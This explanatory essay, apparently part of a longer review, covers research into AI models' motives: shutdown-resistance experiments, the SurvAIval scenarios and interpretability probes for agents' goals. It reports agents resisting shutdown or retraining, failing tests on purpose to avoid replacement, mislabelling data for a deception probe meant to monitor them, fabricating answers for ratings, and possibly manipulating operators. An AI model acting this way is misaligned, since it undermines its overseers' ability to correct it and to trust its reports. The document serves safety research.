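Some readers of the DeepMind post thought it mattered little whether a model was trying to survive or to finish a task, since instrumental convergence would lead capable systems to resist shutdown in almost any task. One of the post's authors replied that better instructions can limit a goal that comes from instructions, but might not limit one the model carries from one context to the next. The experiments don't show how a model with such a persistent goal would behave, because every model was pursuing a task from its prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026),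 a more recent set of shutdown tests, acknowledges the same gap and recommends testing models with planted goals. Its tests also can't detect an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking for a shutdown, and would score that agent as fully compliant.

### Changing who bears the cost

A larger set of experiments has since found evidence for both motives. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. They define self-preservation as any attempt by the agent to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. This occurred in 26% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

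For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote versions that each lowered one pressure. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome its user needed fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which agents cited their own fate as a reason fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by roughly half, but cases citing the agent's own fate did not fall. The stated reasons would be unlikely to change this selectively if they were unrelated to why the agents acted.

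The researchers also wrote matched pairs of scenarios that keep the agent's decision the same and change who or what is affected.

| The agent's decision | When one thing is at stake | When another is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label transcripts honestly to train a deception probe | Mislabels more often in 21% of episodes if the probe will monitor the agent itself | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a human employee |
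| Answer a knowledge test honestly | Fails on purpose in 24% if a high score leads to its replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Resists in 10% if only the agent is lost | 54% if its memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes |

The deception-probe pair is the best evidence here that agents sometimes protect themselves, because somebody is monitored in both versions. The test scores are less conclusive because one version has a drastic consequence and the other has none, so the agents might also fail on purpose to protect somebody else. In the uninstalling scenario, most of the resistance seems to protect the clinic, although an observer who saw only that version would probably call it self-preservation.

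A developer can't assume that one model's motive applies to another. The milder threat cut blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the eight changes. Zhang and colleagues also don't claim to have established the agents' actual motives. Haiku often handed the decision back to the person, and the researchers counted this as delay, but it may just have been caution.

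### Looking for the goal inside the agent

Researchers might need fewer of these experiments if they could find a goal in an agent's activations. Early successes came from small networks trained to play games. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that guided a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found eleven channels (grids of numbers laid out like the maze) that tracked where the cheese was. Raising one number in these grids could draw the mouse towards the corresponding spot, though not reliably.

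Of the studies here, this one comes closest to finding a goal, because the channels marked a destination and changing the marked location partly redirected the mouse. But the edit might have changed the network's estimate of where the cheese was rather than its goal. The network also had other tendencies, such as heading for the top right of the maze, where the cheese had always been during training.

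Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Probes could predict from the network's activations, several steps ahead, which way it would move and push the boxes, and editing these representations changed its play. These plans describe a route, and two agents with different reasons for moving a box to the same square could have the same one.

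Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something similar in a language model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids, described in text, to a goal square. Before the model reasoned about its move, a probe could locate the goal square to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids. After the reasoning, the goal's location was harder to read, but a second probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before. That probe predicted the next five moves correctly at best 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

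The probes therefore recovered the rough location of the goal square and, more clearly, the model's next step. Neither is the goal of reaching the square, which came from the prompt. A model told to avoid the square would also have to represent its location. There is also only weak evidence that the model used the information the probes recovered. When the researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid with the goal elsewhere, its moves changed only if they did this at every layer at once.

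The decoded maps helped explain the model's mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe had decoded, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. Some of that agreement must be chance, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map.

Removing a locked door from the grid gave clearer evidence about what attracted the agent. When the door blocked the route, the agent always fetched the key. Without the door, an agent that wanted the key only to open it should have ignored the key, but this agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

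Arghal and colleagues describe two ways to measure how goal-directed an agent is without looking inside it. Tom Everitt and colleagues compare what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow. An agent that could find the goal square but wandered about would get a low score, and a less capable agent that did its best would get a high one. Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a proposed utility function predicts what the agent does. A developer could use this measure to compare candidate goals, but goals that call for the same actions would get the same score.

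### What these experiments cost

Researchers can only test explanations they have thought of. "Model incrimination" is a recent name for investigating whether ill intent lies behind an AI model's bad behaviour. The paper *Model Incrimination* describes a method that begins by generating hypotheses. Finding unexpected concepts active in the model can help researchers generate them.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far its investigators' best way to check a hypothesis. In one case, they concluded that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history. The concept "deception" might well have been active, but its activation wouldn't have suggested that motive. The investigators also warn that it is hard to know what a change to the prompt changes, as the C-4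 example showed. They didn't use activations, but these could help with that problem too. If an edit is supposed to affect only the rating, a developer could check whether it also activates "test" or "danger".

A model may treat the altered situation as a test, in which case the experiment shows how it behaves in tests. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply. That share rose to 89% when it had been warned in advance. Researchers can check for this effect by removing the model's concepts related to evaluation, as in the blackmail test, or by telling the model it is being evaluated, and then seeing whether its behavior changes. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents they were being evaluated lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%, so suspicion of a test was probably not the main cause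 of that behavior.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, which draws on more than 20 environments, warns that good ones take a lot of time and effort to build. Conflicting instructions or hints in the scenario can cause the behaviour, and investigators then find the designers' mistake instead of the model's motive. Gupta and colleagues use the first shutdown study as their example of failing to control for simpler explanations.

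Experiments also need to control for reflexes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, the coding agent might fill in expected answers out of habit whenever tests fail. It would then keep doing so in every version of the experiment where the tests still failed.

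Incidents that happen only once are the hardest to investigate. A developer that has kept the full record and the same version of the model can restart the agent just before the misconduct, but a simulator has to play any outsiders who were involved. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to study. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs and a change to the prompt halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate fell from 50% to 25%, about 60 runs with each would be enough.

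### Judging interpretability by practical questions

An interpretability team carried out the shutdown investigation using only the model's written reasoning and edits to its prompt. In December 2025, the same team argued for this approach in general in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. After disappointing progress, the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge its work by measurable tasks. One such task is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an undesired behaviour, and the team cites the shutdown work as an example. The paper recommends starting with the simplest method and building new tools only when simple ones fail.

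The argument draws partly on the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant in practice. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from an autoencoder's concepts to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

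For monitoring, a practical standard has a clear advantage because it favors claims that developers can check. If a coding agent fabricates in order to get a good rating, it should stop once the rating is final, and a developer can check whether it does. The claim that "fake" represents deceptive intent can't be tested until someone specifies what the agent would do differently if the concept meant something else. Critics worry that this approach will discourage the open-ended research that leads to fundamental discoveries.

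The team acknowledges a weakness in this standard. A method can pass a practical task and still fail at the real problem, as a lie detector would if it caught only models that wrote down their plan to lie. Similarly, a method that predicts when an agent stops resisting shutdown in a maths exercise may not predict what the agent will do when it has its own reasons to stay on.
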